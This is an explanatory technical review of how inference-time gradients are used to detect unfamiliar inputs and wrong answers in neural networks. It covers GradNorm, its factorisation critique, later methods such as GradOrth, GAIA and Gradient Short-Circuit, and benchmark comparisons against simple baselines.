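# What inference-time gradients reveal about a model's own errors and unfamiliar inputs

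## What a gradient at inference time is, and how detectors are scored

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training uses gradients to set these weights. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which a measure of error, the loss, would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. After training, the weights stay fixed, and in ordinary use, or inference, the network turns inputs into outputs. Engineers can also compute gradients at this stage. An inference-time gradient is the derivative of a loss or an output for one new input, computed after training without updating the model.

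Researchers use these derivatives to flag inputs unlike the training data, estimate uncertainty, catch false answers from language models and find the training examples behind an answer. They do this because a network produces an answer for any input, even nonsense, and often assigns that answer a high probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

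### Forward pass, loss and backward pass

The forward pass is the ordinary computation from input to output. In an image classifier, the first layer multiplies the pixel values by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate values are called activations. The last linear layer converts the final vector of activations into one score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

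A language model works in much the same way, but it predicts tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of classes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases: an embedding maps each token of the prompt to a vector, a stack of transformer blocks transforms those vectors, and an unembedding turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state.

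A loss is a single number computed by comparing the network's output with a target label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct class is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that class. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

The backward pass runs from the loss toward the input. It uses the chain rule to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits, then the last layer's weights and inputs, then those of the layer before, until every weight has a derivative. Training then uses the gradient ∇L to update the weights, θ′ = θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights and η is a small step size. The gradient depends only on the input, the target and the current weights, so it can be computed at inference without the update step.

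Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, argue that the gradient is informative because its size governs how far a training step would move the weights, and a trained network should need only a small move to accommodate an input similar to its training data.

### The missing target

In training, the target for the loss is a human label or the next word of a real text. At inference the true answer is unknown, so every method measures the loss against a substitute target.

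The most natural stand-in for the true label is the model's own answer. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) computes the loss as if the predicted class were correct. It interprets a large gradient as "re-learning-stress", meaning that the weights would have to change a good deal to fit the prediction even if it were true. *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (Ash, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same substitution to choose which unlabelled examples to send to a human annotator.

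Other targets do not depend on the model's prediction. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) presented GradNorm, a score for spotting unfamiliar images, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. Its target is a uniform distribution, which gives each of C classes probability 1/C. Lee and AlRegib used what they call a confounding label, which in their experiments marked every class as correct at once.

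A compromise is to average over labels. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, averaged the size of the gradient for each possible label, weighting each size by the probability the network had assigned to that label. Averaging the gradients before taking the size would give exactly zero, because the weighted errors cancel.

Language models have endless possible answers, so *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses fixed phrases as targets. It appends "Sure" or "Unfortunately" to each question and computes the loss on that word alone, regardless of what the model would have replied. This makes the questions comparable, but the target concerns the model's readiness to answer or decline, and only experiments can establish how that relates to the truth of the answer.

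### The gradient of the last layer

In the last linear layer the gradient has a form simple enough to derive in a few lines. Let h be the hidden vector entering the layer, W its weight matrix and z = Wh + b its logits. Let p be the softmax probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and let t be the target, written as a list of probabilities that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σᵢ tᵢzᵢ.

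Differentiating with respect to one logit gives ∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ, the prediction minus the target. Since the weight Wᵢⱼ affects the loss only by multiplying hⱼ on its way into zᵢ, its derivative is (pᵢ − tᵢ)hⱼ. For the whole matrix,

∂L/∂W = (p − t)hᵀ.

This gradient is the outer product of the error p − t and h, so each of its entries is an entry of p − t times an entry of h. Its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) therefore equals the L1 norm of p − t times the L1 norm of h, and its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) factors in the same way.

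An invented example with three classes and h = (2, 1) shows how much the choice of target matters. The network is uncertain on one input, with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and confident on another, with p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

| Target | L1 norm, hesitant input | L1 norm, confident input |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer (class 1) | 1.80 | 0.12 |
| Uniform distribution | 2.20 | 3.88 |
| Average size over predicted labels | 2.76 | 0.24 |
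| True answer, if it is class 2 | 4.80 | 5.94 |

The size of a gradient can be interpreted only if we know which target the loss was measured against. Lower confidence makes the gradient larger when the target is the model's own answer, but smaller when the target is uniform. Huang and colleagues observed both trends in a single classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones when the target was the predicted label, and larger gradients when it was uniform.

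The bottom row of the table would be the most useful for detection, but it requires the true label, which is unavailable at inference time. Ash and colleagues proved that, of all single labels, the predicted one gives the gradient with the smallest L2 norm in this layer, so that norm is a lower bound on the norm for the true label. The same holds for the L1 norm. But the bound can be very loose. If the confident prediction is wrong, the gradient toward the true label has size 5.94, while the gradient toward the predicted label has size 0.12, the same as if the prediction were right. With the predicted label as the target, a confident error is therefore almost undetectable from p − t, and any evidence of it has to come from h or from deeper layers.

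### Deeper layers, and the choices that define a method

The outer-product form holds in every linear layer. If a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, the gradient for W on that input is δaᵀ, where δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The forward pass computes a, and the backward pass computes δ. At the top of the network, δ is p − t. Further down, the backward pass has multiplied that error by the weights of all the layers above and the slopes of their nonlinear functions, so δ reflects how strongly a change in the layer's output would affect the loss. In a language model, the same matrix processes every token, so the gradient is a sum of these products over token positions, and its size is generally no longer the size of a single a times the size of a single δ.

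Lee and AlRegib argue that this mixture of activations and error gives gradients an advantage over methods that use only activations. Igoe and colleagues respond that gradients have no such advantage in the last layer, because h and p are both available after the forward pass and can be combined without differentiation. The dispute is harder to settle for earlier layers.

Three choices define any gradient method: the target, the variables it is differentiated with respect to, and how the gradient is summarized. Most of the methods above differentiate with respect to some or all of the model's parameters, but a method can also use hidden states or the input. ODIN, the detector that Huang and colleagues name as their inspiration, uses the input. It computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, alters the image slightly to make the predicted class more probable, and then uses the altered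 image's softmax score.

A parameter gradient has one entry per weight, and a language model can have billions of weights, so detectors have to summarize it. Some methods keep only the gradient's size. Oberdiek and colleagues tried two norms along with the minimum, maximum, mean, skewness and kurtosis of the entries. Kamat and colleagues discarded size, on the ground that it fluctuates with the length of the text, and used direction instead. They measured the angle between a question's gradient and the average gradients of questions that the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined. Other methods record how the loss or its gradient changes when noise is added to the input or the weights. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples on a prediction, compare the new input's gradient with the gradients of the training data.

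### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

These detectors are used to recognise out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and to recognise wrong answers. The two purposes are easy to confuse, but Hendrycks and Gimpel posed them as separate problems, and a model can answer an OOD input correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give an example of both from one classifier of small photographs. They brightened the test images step by step, and accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. At the strongest setting, the classifier still recognised a cat in an image quite unlike anything in its training set, but it misclassified a frog in an unaltered image. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected the correct answer about the cat and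 accepted the wrong one about the frog. Nobody can say, moreover, at which brightness the images became OOD. The two problems partly merge only when an input belongs to none of the classes the network can name, since every answer is then wrong.

In language models, the errors of interest are hallucinations. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines these as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by evidence. They can also occur on familiar inputs. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then reworded the prompts until it answered incorrectly. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty. Tests for unfamiliarity or hesitation have little to detect in such cases.

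Detectors can also mistake in-distribution inputs for OOD ones. A blurred digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is an ordinary example in a digit dataset, but a classifier should be unsure about it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty-based detectors flag such inputs as OOD, and that larger models and more data do not fix this because the detectors measure the wrong quantity.

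One response, used by Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, is to accept a prediction only if one score passes a threshold for familiarity and another passes a threshold for correctness. They compare two versions of the same image classifier to show why a single test can mislead. The version trained with CutMix, which splices training images together, was better at spotting unfamiliar images but worse at ranking its own mistakes. The plainly trained version did better when both tasks were judged together.

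### AUROC and FPR95

A detector outputs a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. To compare detectors without fixing that threshold, most papers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the share of negative cases falsely flagged as the threshold moves. As Hendrycks and Gimpel also explain, the area is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.3, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

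An AUROC measures how well a particular detector does on a particular task. Oberdiek and colleagues trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and scored inputs by the L2 norm of the gradient toward the predicted class. The AUROC was 0.978 for telling misclassified digits from correctly classified ones, 0.873 for telling letters from correctly classified digits, and 0.983 for small grey photographs. The largest class probability, which needs no backward pass, scored 0.978, 0.876 and 0.991 on the same tasks. On its own, the gradient norm did no better than the probability in that experiment.

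The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier erred on 1.7% of its test images, and their detector found those errors with an AUROC of 0.97. The area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.48. When errors are that rare, false alarms can outnumber detected errors even if only a small fraction of correct answers are flagged.

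Work on unfamiliar images usually also reports FPR95, the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. FPR95 is a harsher test than the AUROC because it measures performance at a single demanding threshold. Huang and colleagues report results for the largest class probability of an ImageNet classifier, tested against four collections of OOD images. Its FPR95 was 77%, even though its average AUROC of 0.79 sounds respectable.

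### Detectors that need no gradient

A gradient method requires a backward pass, so it should outperform detectors that don't need one. The simplest of these is the maximum probability, max pᵢ, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally, since their digit classifier gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%. It works as a detector because correct answers usually score even higher.

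Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, uses the whole distribution instead of only its highest probability. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. For a language model, one can compute it over tokens or whole answers, but differences in wording then count as uncertainty.

Semantic entropy removes that defect. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to the same question and use a smaller language model to group those that imply each other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and take the entropy over groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Ordinary entropy is 0.94, and merging the first two answers lowers it to 0.33. The method requires no training but does require repeated generation.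 Kuhn et al. found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer in a new prompt and asked whether it was true. Models tend to rate their own samples as plausible, which makes the task harder. Showing them several alternative samples first improved the results.

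Probes are small classifiers trained on labelled examples to predict from hidden states whether an answer is correct. Some work before the model answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained one, called P(IK) for "I know", to estimate from the question alone how likely the model was to answer correctly. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions well on material like its training data, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

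A probe's quality also depends on its labels, which usually come from marking the model's single most likely answer right or wrong. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) points out that this can badly misstate the risk of error. If a model gives one wrong answer 55% of the time and the right answer otherwise, the label implies that the model is always wrong, when its true error rate is 55%. The paper instead samples many answers and trains the probe on the fraction that are wrong.

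## Gradient size as a test for unfamiliar images

Lee and AlRegib (2020) and Huang and colleagues (2021) both used the size of a gradient to detect unfamiliar images. Lee and AlRegib argued that unfamiliar images should produce larger gradients than familiar ones, while Huang and colleagues argued that the gradients should be smaller. Both groups reported that their detectors worked, which is possible because they measured the loss against different targets. Much of the later work is an argument about what each detector was responding to.

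### Larger gradients for unfamiliar images

Lee and AlRegib expected unfamiliar images to require larger weight updates because the network hasn't learned features that describe them. In their example, a classifier trained only on dogs and horses is updated until it labels a picture "car". If the picture shows a dog, the network already has features that describe it, and only the link from those features to the new label has to change. If the picture resembles nothing in the training data, the network needs new features as well.

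Their confounding label, a vector of ones, is not a probability distribution, so they used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If ŷᵢ is the probability of "yes" for class i, the loss over C classes is

J = −(1/C) Σᵢ log ŷᵢ.

They backpropagated this loss through every layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and computed the squared L2 norm of the gradient separately for each layer's weights and biases. This gives each image a list of gradient sizes instead of a single score. They then trained a second, very small network to classify these lists as familiar or unfamiliar. By the argument above, unfamiliar images should produce larger gradients, but the detector doesn't depend on this because the second network can learn any pattern that separates the two groups.

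The prediction held in a preliminary test. A network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, produced small gradients for new digits and much larger ones for photographs, although some layers separated the two better than others. The loss values for digits and photographs overlapped.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, the gradient detector was close to perfect at recognising photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with an AUROC of 0.998. The maximum probability scored 0.883. The strongest competitor, which measures how far an image's hidden features lie from those of each training class (the Mahalanobis distance), scored 0.971. It did clearly better than the gradient detector on TinyImageNet, a collection of varied objects, scoring 0.997 to the gradient detector's 0.932. The gradient detector also recognised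 blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, even at the mildest setting. On traffic signs, it was at chance level for mild noise (0.502) and reached 0.948 only for the most severe noise.

These numbers come from a second network that had already seen examples of the kinds of unfamiliar image it was supposed to detect. It was trained on 40% of the familiar and unfamiliar images, validated on another 40% and tested on the remaining 20%. When Huang and colleagues repeated the method on an ImageNet classifier, with random noise in place of the unfamiliar training examples, the average AUROC was 0.783. The classifier and test images also changed, so we cannot attribute the whole drop to the missing examples, but 0.783 is the fairer guide to how well the method detects kinds of image it has not trained on.

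The same approach had some success with adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network err. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) kept the label of ones and again trained the detector on examples of the kind of image it had to detect. Against projected gradient descent, a widely used attack, the gradient detector scored 0.958 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.760 for the best Mahalanobis variant. The Mahalanobis distance did better against the older fast gradient sign method, with an almost perfect score compared with the gradient detector's 0.935.

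### GradNorm and smaller gradients

GradNorm needs no second network and no unfamiliar examples. Its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution u to the prediction p, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

D(u ‖ p) = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ − log C.

The final term is a constant, so the gradient is the same as for cross-entropy with a uniform target. GradNorm computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the last layer's weights only, sums the absolute values of its entries, and flags the image as unfamiliar if the total is low. The reasoning is that a familiar image produces a prediction concentrated on one class, which is far from uniform, so the gradient is large. An unfamiliar image should produce a prediction closer to uniform, and therefore a smaller gradient.

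Huang and colleagues tested the score on a 101-layer ResNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from four collections, with overlapping categories removed: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. Averaged over the four, GradNorm had an FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 71.0% for the energy score, the best of the older methods tested. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 16.33%" is this difference in percentage points. The energy score, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), is a smooth version of the largest logit. It needs no gradient and tends to be higher for familiar images. On a second architecture, DenseNet-121, GradNorm's FPR95 was 10.3 points lower than the energy score's (41.0% against 51.3%).

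This improved on the 2021 baselines, but the detector still accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images on the main network.

The FPR95 depended heavily on which layer the gradients came from. The last layer alone gave the best result, 54.7%, compared with 73.5% for the first block of the network, 65.1% for the fourth and last block, and 69.4% for all parameters together. This fits poorly with the idea that gradients reveal missing features, because the layers that compute the features were the least useful. The choice of norm mattered just as much, with 54.7% for L1, 76.8% for L2 and 83.6% for the single largest entry. Larger networks did worse, and tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised the FPR95 from 55.8% to 66.2%.

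### What the score contains

Like the size of any last-layer gradient, GradNorm's score splits into an error factor and a factor for the hidden vector h. With a uniform target the error for class k is pₖ − 1/C, which gives

S = Σₖ Σⱼ |pₖ − 1/C| |hⱼ| = ‖h‖₁ × Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|.

GradNorm is therefore the L1 norm of the hidden vector times the summed distance of the prediction from uniform. Huang and colleagues derived this factorization and saw it as a strength because the score combines information from the features and the output. The product had an average AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.747 for the hidden norm alone and 0.817 for the distance from uniform alone.

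An invented example with three classes shows how the factors interact.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of h | 10 | 6 |
| Prediction p | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Distance of p from uniform | 1.13 | 0.33 |
| GradNorm score | 11.3 | 2.0 |
| Distance of p from the model's top label | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Score with the top label as target | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With the model's own top label as the target, the unfamiliar image has the larger gradient. The example also suggests why that target makes a worse detector. With the uniform target, the familiar image's output is 3.4 times as far from the target, and its larger hidden norm widens the gradient ratio to 5.7. With the top label, the unfamiliar image's output is five times as far from the target, but its smaller hidden norm narrows the ratio to 3. Huang and colleagues observed heavy overlap between familiar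 and unfamiliar images with the top label as target. On the SUN collection, switching to the uniform target lowered the FPR95 by 48 points.

The L2 norm of the gradient factors in the same way, so an experiment that compares different norms of the gradient is comparing different ways to measure the size of a hidden vector and a probability vector.

### Whether the score needs a gradient

Igoe and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the factorisation in 2022. They suggested that if the score is a product of two quantities from the forward pass, its success might have nothing to do with gradients.

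They first asked whether GradNorm's loss was special. They compared seven gradient scores on six pairs of datasets, using networks trained on MNIST, SVHN or CIFAR-10 and treating each of the other two datasets as unfamiliar. The scores differ in how they weight the possible labels, which norm they use, and whether they average over labels before or after taking the norm. One of them, ExGrad, is the researchers' own proposal and is the probability-weighted average of the gradients' L1 norms. The table gives each score's mean AUROC over the six pairs.

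| Score | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 norm of the average gradient, labels weighted by p | 0.741 | 0.725 |
| Average L1 norm, labels weighted equally | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels weighted equally | 0.887 | 0.867 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.892 |
| Squared L2 norms weighted by log p | 0.910 | 0.921 |
| Average squared L2 norm, labels weighted by p | 0.919 | 0.921 |
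| ExGrad | 0.925 | 0.926 |
| Output term of ExGrad alone | 0.933 | none needed |
| Output term of GradNorm alone | 0.935 | none needed |

The two best scores use no gradient. GradNorm's output term, which is the distance of p from uniform, did better overall without the hidden norm (0.935) than with it (0.906). Results varied from pair to pair, with standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.09 for the scores near the bottom of the table, so the gap between 0.925 and 0.935 means little. The effect of the hidden norm also depended on the pair. It raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 for a CIFAR-10 network shown house numbers, but lowered it from 0.974 to 0.896 for an MNIST network shown CIFAR-10 photographs.

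The score in the top row should be exactly zero for every input because the weighted errors cancel. Its AUROC of 0.74 can therefore only reflect rounding error or some detail of the implementation, which shows how easily a detector can score above 0.5 on these small datasets.

ExGrad also factorises. Its output term is proportional to Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is small when the network is confident. The hidden norm is often large for familiar images, so it works against the output term, as it did with the top label in the example above. This did little harm on small datasets, but on ImageNet ExGrad fell to 0.694. Igoe and colleagues found the cause unclear and suspected the large number of classes. The opposing factors probably contributed, because the hidden norm did help the other output terms on ImageNet.

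The ImageNet experiment used the same network and the same four collections of unfamiliar images as the original GradNorm paper. Among the output terms alone, the maximum probability scored 0.792, the distance from uniform 0.816 and energy 0.827. Multiplying each by the L1 norm of h raised the scores to 0.821, 0.864 and 0.879. GradNorm is the product of that norm and the distance from uniform, so its score was 0.864. The norm times energy does not come from differentiating GradNorm's loss, but it scored highest overall and beat GradNorm on each of the four collections.

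They then varied the norm of h and reached 0.917 with an exponent of 0.3 instead of 1. A small exponent reduces the influence of a few very large activations. They concede that this result is not quite fair because they picked the exponent on the test set, so it only indicates what a better measure of h might achieve.

#### BatchGrad

The remaining experiment directly addressed what Igoe and colleagues call the feature-extraction hypothesis. It holds that if fitting an image requires a large change to a well-trained network, the image must be novel, because most of the network is devoted to extracting features. They objected that a gradient for a single image poses too easy a problem, since the network can give one image a uniform prediction by changing its output only at that point, without learning anything about images in general.

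BatchGrad is meant to pose a harder problem. It adds the loss for one training image from each class to the loss for the new image, so that the network would have to accommodate the new image without forgetting the old ones. It then computes the L1 norm of the combined gradient and averages over labels as ExGrad does. Gradients from the last layer scored 0.925 and gradients from all layers together scored 0.787, the opposite of what we would expect if missing features were the main factor.

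The experiment is less decisive than it seems. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if the training images stay the same, BatchGrad adds one fixed vector to the gradient of every new image. That shifts the score, but it does not measure how hard it would be to fit all the images at once, which would require training steps. The all-layer result also had a standard deviation of 0.224 across the six pairs, which suggests that the method failed badly on some pairs and did well on others. Stronger evidence against the hypothesis is that adding the earlier layers did not help or made results worse in the original GradNorm experiments and in most of the rows above.

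#### What remains open

The analysis shows that GradNorm's score is a function of h and p, so it can be computed from the forward pass alone. A different function of the same two quantities works better.

The study by Igoe and colleagues does not settle whether gradients are useless. They say that gradients may contain useful information that existing methods failed to exploit. All seven of their scores reduce the gradient to a single size, which discards its direction and the differences between layers. They also did not test Lee and AlRegib's detector, which keeps a separate size for each layer. They describe that detector's target as a uniform distribution, but it is a label of all ones. A uniform target requires only that the logits be equal, while a label of all ones under binary cross-entropy pushes every logit upward without limit. The two early papers can therefore both be right about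 whether their gradients get larger or smaller.

### Subspaces, directions and attributions

Later detectors try to use more of the gradient than its size. *GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses the direction of the last-layer gradient. It takes a small sample of training images, ten per class for ImageNet, and collects their hidden vectors in a matrix. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, then yields the subspace that accounts for 97% of the matrix's squared size. For a new image, GradOrth projects the last-layer gradient onto this subspace and measures the length of the projection. A short projection means the image has little in common with the training data.

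On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the same four unfamiliar collections, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of about 19%, compared with 40% for GradNorm. The next best method, at 23%, was a version of ASH, which deletes most of the activations in a late layer before computing an energy score. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, GradOrth had 33% and the best version of ASH had 41%.

These are strong results, but the argument of Igoe and colleagues applies to them without change. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the subspace. The last-layer gradient is (p − t)hᵀ, and its projection is (p − t)(Ph)ᵀ, whose L2 norm is

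‖p − t‖₂ × ‖Ph‖₂.

So GradOrth is also an error size times a feature size, whatever the target t. Its gain over GradNorm comes from P, not from the backward pass. P is computed from the activations of training images and removes the part of h that familiar images rarely use. Igoe and colleagues had predicted that progress would come from more sophisticated measures of the hidden vector, and GradOrth is a good example.

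*Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) uses the complete parameter gradient, including the deep layers. That gradient is far too large to store or compare directly, but the paper assumes that gradients lie close to a space of relatively few dimensions. It finds the main directions of variation by computing the leading eigenvectors of the gradients' covariance matrix. It then projects each new gradient onto them and passes the resulting short vector to an existing type of detector, such as one based on energy or feature values. The paper reports better results than competing methods on both of its benchmarks. This method can't be factored into one h and one p, because each layer's gradient has its own activations and backpropagated error.

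#### Derivatives with respect to internal features

*GAIA* (2023) uses gradients with respect to a convolutional network's feature maps, the grids of activations inside it, rather than its weights. Attribution methods explain an image classifier's decision by differentiating the predicted class's score with respect to these maps. A large derivative marks a part of the image that matters to the decision. The resulting attribution map usually picks out a familiar object, but it tends to be disordered when the image is outside all the known classes. GAIA measures this disorder in two ways.

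GAIA-Z counts the derivatives that are not zero. If a derivative is zero, a small change in the corresponding activation would not affect the class score. For familiar images, many derivatives are zero, so the decision depends on a limited part of the feature map. Far fewer are zero for unfamiliar images, and the difference grows in deeper layers.

GAIA-A averages the derivatives over each channel of a feature map. It splits the derivatives into two parts at the network's last feature map. The inner part is the derivative of the last map with respect to earlier features, and the output part is the derivative of Σₖ log pₖ with respect to the last map. That sum is −C times the cross-entropy with a uniform target, so it is essentially GradNorm's loss. The inner part is larger for unfamiliar images and the output part is smaller, so GAIA-A divides the average inner derivative by the square root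 of the average output derivative. The final score is the square root of the sum of the squared results over all channels. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 56.7% with the inner part alone, 67.0% with the output part alone, and 37.4% with the two combined.

This opposition between the two parts may also help explain why GradNorm did worse with all layers than with the last layer alone. If the output error shrinks for unfamiliar images while the inner derivatives that multiply it grow, the two partly cancel in the gradient of a deep layer.

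On a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z had an FPR95 of 3.3%, compared with 26.4% for ASH. With the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, it had 29.1%, compared with 74.5% for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. The advantage was less reliable in other tests. On a different CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z accepted 87% of the TinyImageNet images. On ImageNet, with the network from the GradNorm paper, GAIA-A improved on GradNorm by 17 points but did worse than ASH (32.2%), although *GAIA* notes that ASH needed careful tuning and GAIA needed none. Both versions perform poorly on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Attribution methods are less developed for these models.

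GAIA is the best reason so far not to generalize the GradNorm result to all gradients. Its scores come from inside the network, depend on how the layers interact, and cannot be reduced to a norm of h times a function of p. The early layers were still of little use. On ImageNet, GAIA-Z performed at chance level with the first block and best with the last.

### Gradient Short-Circuit

A detector can also use a gradient to decide what to change inside the network. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) is based on the idea that high confidence on an unfamiliar image often comes from a few features that happen to match the wrong class. Removing those features should lower the confidence sharply, whereas confidence on a familiar image should hardly change because many features support it.

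The method works on the hidden vector h before the last layer. After an ordinary forward pass, it computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to h and sets to zero the 5% of coordinates where the gradient is largest in absolute value. Running the rest of the network again would give the new logits, but the method estimates them with a first-order approximation,

z′ ≈ z + (∂z/∂h)(h′ − h),

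where h′ is the altered vector. It then computes the energy score from z′ and flags the image if the score is low.

With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, Gradient Short-Circuit had an average FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 13.9% for the best alternative, a density-based method called ConjNorm. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 23.2% and 28.3%. Gradient Short-Circuit also beat ConjNorm by about three points on two transformers trained on ImageNet.

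But the gradient plays a smaller role here than the method's name suggests. When the last layer is linear, as in a standard DenseNet or ResNet, z = Wh + b, and the gradient of one logit with respect to h is that class's row of weights, so it depends on the image only through the choice of class. The method therefore deletes the same coordinates of h for every image that the network assigns to a given class, and these could be listed in advance without a backward pass. The approximation also becomes exact. Gu and colleagues motivate the method by observing that gradients point in consistent directions around familiar images and in scattered directions around unfamiliar ones. At a linear last layer, however, two images with the same predicted class have identical gradients, so such scatter cannot explain why the method works there, though dependence on a few features still could.

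Gradient Short-Circuit's ImageNet comparison on ResNet-50 should also be read with caution. Its rows for the maximum probability, ODIN, energy and ReAct are identical to those for MobileNetV2, a different network. Behpour and colleagues report much better ResNet-50 results for several of these methods. For example, they give ReAct an FPR95 of 20.4% on iNaturalist, compared with 42.4% in Gradient Short-Circuit. The comparison also omits ASH on ResNet-50, for which Behpour and colleagues report an average of 22.7%, slightly better than Gradient Short-Circuit's 24.9%. The claim to lead on ImageNet therefore looks doubtful, while the improvement on CIFAR looks more solid.

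### GradNorm on current benchmarks

Each paper above reports that its own method wins, so independent benchmarks are a better guide. The most widely used is OpenOOD, which runs all detectors on the same networks and images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly 40 methods and tuned their settings on separate validation images, whereas some earlier papers had tuned on the test images. It also split the unfamiliar images into two groups. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, near-OOD images include CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the training data, and far-OOD images include digits and textures, which differ more obviously. Resemblance is hard to define for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so there the benchmark groups each collection by how hard its images are to detect.

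The table compares the AUROC of GradNorm with that of the maximum probability.

| Training data | GradNorm, near | Maximum probability, near | GradNorm, far | Maximum probability, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.549 | 0.880 | 0.576 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.803 | 0.691 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.728 | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.852 |

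GradNorm beats the field's simplest baseline on the far-OOD images for the full ImageNet, but does worse than it in the other seven cases, and on CIFAR-10 it is barely above chance. The ImageNet far-OOD case is close to the setting in which Huang and colleagues introduced GradNorm, and it includes two of their four image collections, iNaturalist and Textures.

Papers report quite different results for gradient size on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.931 on a 20-layer ResNet, and Behpour and colleagues 0.930 on a DenseNet, but *GAIA* reports 0.714 on a 34-layer ResNet and 0.643 on a wide ResNet. The sets of unfamiliar images are not identical, though all of them include house numbers, textures and scenes. The AUROC for the maximum probability stays between 0.89 and 0.93 in all these comparisons.

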